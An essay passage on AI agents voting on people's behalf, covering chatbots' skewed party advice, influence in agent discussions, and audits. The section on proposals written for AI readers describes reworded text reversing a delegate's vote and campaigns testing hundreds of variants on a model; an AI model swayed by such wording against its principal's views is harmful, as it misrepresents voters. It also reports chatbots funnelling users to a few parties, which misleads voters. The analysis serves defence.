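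This is a good result for delegates, but it depends on a favourable setting. The electorate never changes, and a delegate can learn only if its voter has taken part before and her past choices help predict her later ones. Shah and colleagues have in mind people who miss a vote through illness, an emergency or some other obstacle and who may well have views on the question, rather than members who stay away because they have no view. "Not significantly different" also does not rule out differences too small for the simulation to detect.

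Mistakes can do more damage under these rules than in a single vote, because past results affect later voting weights. Suppose a delegate approves of A for a principal who wants B, and A wins. The rule records a win for her and lowers her weight in the next round, even though she opposed the result. If the delegate kept making the same mistake, the rule would count her as satisfied even though she kept losing.

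### Biases that many delegates share

Most of the evidence that AI models make mistakes in the same direction comes from chatbots' advice on which party to vote for. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting aids (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, it was above 80%. Some other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when the user's views matched theirs exactly.

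Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, counts 15 parties in that contest and says one in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice. Suppose a tenth of the electorate followed such advice, and 30% of them would otherwise have chosen one of the two favoured parties. Those parties would gain about 2.6% of the national vote, or about four of the 150 seats in parliament.

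Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that almost any right-wing preference led chatbots to name the PVV, and almost any left-wing one led them to name GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots seem to have sorted users into left and right and then named the best-known party on that side. NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* describes a second test, in which the Dutch privacy regulator found that chatbots overlooked local parties. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information about those parties.

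The Dutch figures don't show how often delegates would misread voters on a ballot measure, or which side would benefit, because recommending a party is a different task from voting on an issue. To recommend a party, a chatbot needs information on what all 15 stand for and how much each of their positions matters to the user. It can have the user's views right and still fail because it has little information about the CDA. A delegate voting on a parking charge has the proposal's text and only two possible answers. The figures do suggest that a model lacking information falls back on whatever is most familiar, and this could happen with an obscure local measure as well as an obscure local party.

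Using models from several companies may not solve this. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models from three companies 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. All five recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study in which all the most popular chatbots favoured certain parties. Those findings concern parties too, but the agents on Habermolt, including those that users ran themselves, also wrote similar opinions on issues. If companies train their models in similar ways on similar text, an electorate that uses five models may have far fewer than five independent sources of error.

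### Delegates that talk before they vote

If delegates discuss a proposal before voting, a persuasive delegate can affect many votes instead of only its own. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents in which each agent represented one person and the group divided a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as four ways of protecting privacy. The agents negotiated rather than voted, but delegates that draft or amend proposals would do something similar.

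The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions on behalf of invented people. They measured each person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one she wanted. If she wanted to give priority $i$ a percentage $p_i$, and the group gave it $g_i$, the score was

$$100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i - g_i|.$$

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would score 80 if the group settled on 25 for each.

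People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to ask for specific numbers. Exaggerated demands worked less well than honest ones, but better than giving no numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Telling agents to argue more or less analytically made no clear difference.

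An agent can gain influence by being long-winded and stubborn, which has little to do with how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. A principal who knows this, or who can pay for a better model, gets more than an equal say, even if every agent has one vote at the end. If everyone tells their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, the advantage may disappear, but the discussion could become worse for all of them. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they haven't tested this.

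Discussion may also strengthen shared biases. Anthis and colleagues cite one experiment in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own views as they debated, and another in which groups of agents developed biases that no single agent had. In their own early trials, agents wrote policy statements instead of dividing a budget, and all 1,000 discussions of AI regulation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, as few groups of people would.

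The researchers then recruited 746 people in the United States, each of whom tried three methods: joining the discussion alongside four AI agents, sending an agent that had interviewed them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Most preferred to take part themselves.

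Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part in person, based on one questionnaire. Effect sizes from participants' direct comparisons of the three methods imply 58%, and ratings during the discussions imply only 40%. On fairness, agents closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

Better predictions might not close the rest of the gap. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their views of that accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part. They also changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion, compared with 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is small, but it fits the worry that people who delegate do less of the thinking that forms opinions. However, the alternative to sending an agent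 was an online discussion with four AIs. When the researchers asked about a discussion with other people instead, opinion split evenly.

### Proposals written for AI readers

People who want a proposal to pass often write the text that a delegate must read before voting. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall reports that he needed about ten minutes to find a change to a proposal's text that reversed his delegate's vote. His AI imitation of the proxy adviser ISS also changed its position on one proposal, about diversity programmes at Disney, after he altered the text. It was much harder to sway than the same kind of AI without ISS's principles, which suggests that a detailed statement of the principal's views gives some protection.

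Campaigns have always chosen words to win over voters, and Hall accepts that some of this is not new. But a campaign can cheaply and privately test 500 versions of a sentence on a widely used AI model, which it can't do with the people who will later vote, and those people vary more. A version that sways one delegate will probably sway many others that run on the same model, except where their principals' profiles are clear enough to prevent this.

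A modest effect on one model could decide a vote. Suppose 48% of voters support a measure, and one model casts 30% of all votes. If a carefully tested wording changes 15% of that model's no votes to yes, the measure gains 2.3 points and passes with 50.3%. Hall imagines a future in which three systems cast 80% of shareholder votes, and both companies and activists study those systems instead of persuading shareholders. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis already have over 90% of their market, so the concentration would not be new, but proposal writers would have a much easier way to exploit it.

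Hall suggests several defences. Designers can instruct delegates to judge what a proposal would require and ignore claims about who supports it. AI companies can train their models to resist manipulation, offer models with different political leanings, and warn users when a small change in wording changes the recommendation. A delegate could act on such a warning by rewriting the proposal in neutral language, voting on both versions, and asking its principal if the votes differed. This should catch many attempts at manipulation. However, the same model would write the neutral version, so that version might still be misleading if the original were misleading enough.

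Using different models would help only if the same wording didn't mislead them all, and their shared biases suggest it might. The strongest protection is probably Hall's rule that AI should only advise, but under that rule voters have to read the advice and decide for themselves.

Regulators have started with chatbots that give voting advice. Brazil's electoral court banned such advice in March 2026. Erikson considers the ban excessive and prefers independent audits and rules that make chatbots disclose political advertising. The Dutch authority wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI. In an answer to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government confirms that systems used to influence how people vote are high-risk, but says national law doesn't yet give it enough power to regulate general chatbots as voting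 aids.

An audit could check whether delegates misread one side more often than the other, whatever the cause. Before the poll closes, officials could ask 1,000 randomly chosen principals to cast their own votes without seeing what their delegates had chosen. In the earlier example, where delegates misread 20% of supporters and 10% of opponents, the sample would contain about 104 misread supporters and 48 misread opponents, a difference far too large to be chance. Officials could use the two error rates to work back from the 46.4% yes vote to the true 52%. But it would be hard to justify passing a measure with 46.4% of the vote, so they would need a rule, agreed in advance, for which audit results would send the question back to the voters themselves.
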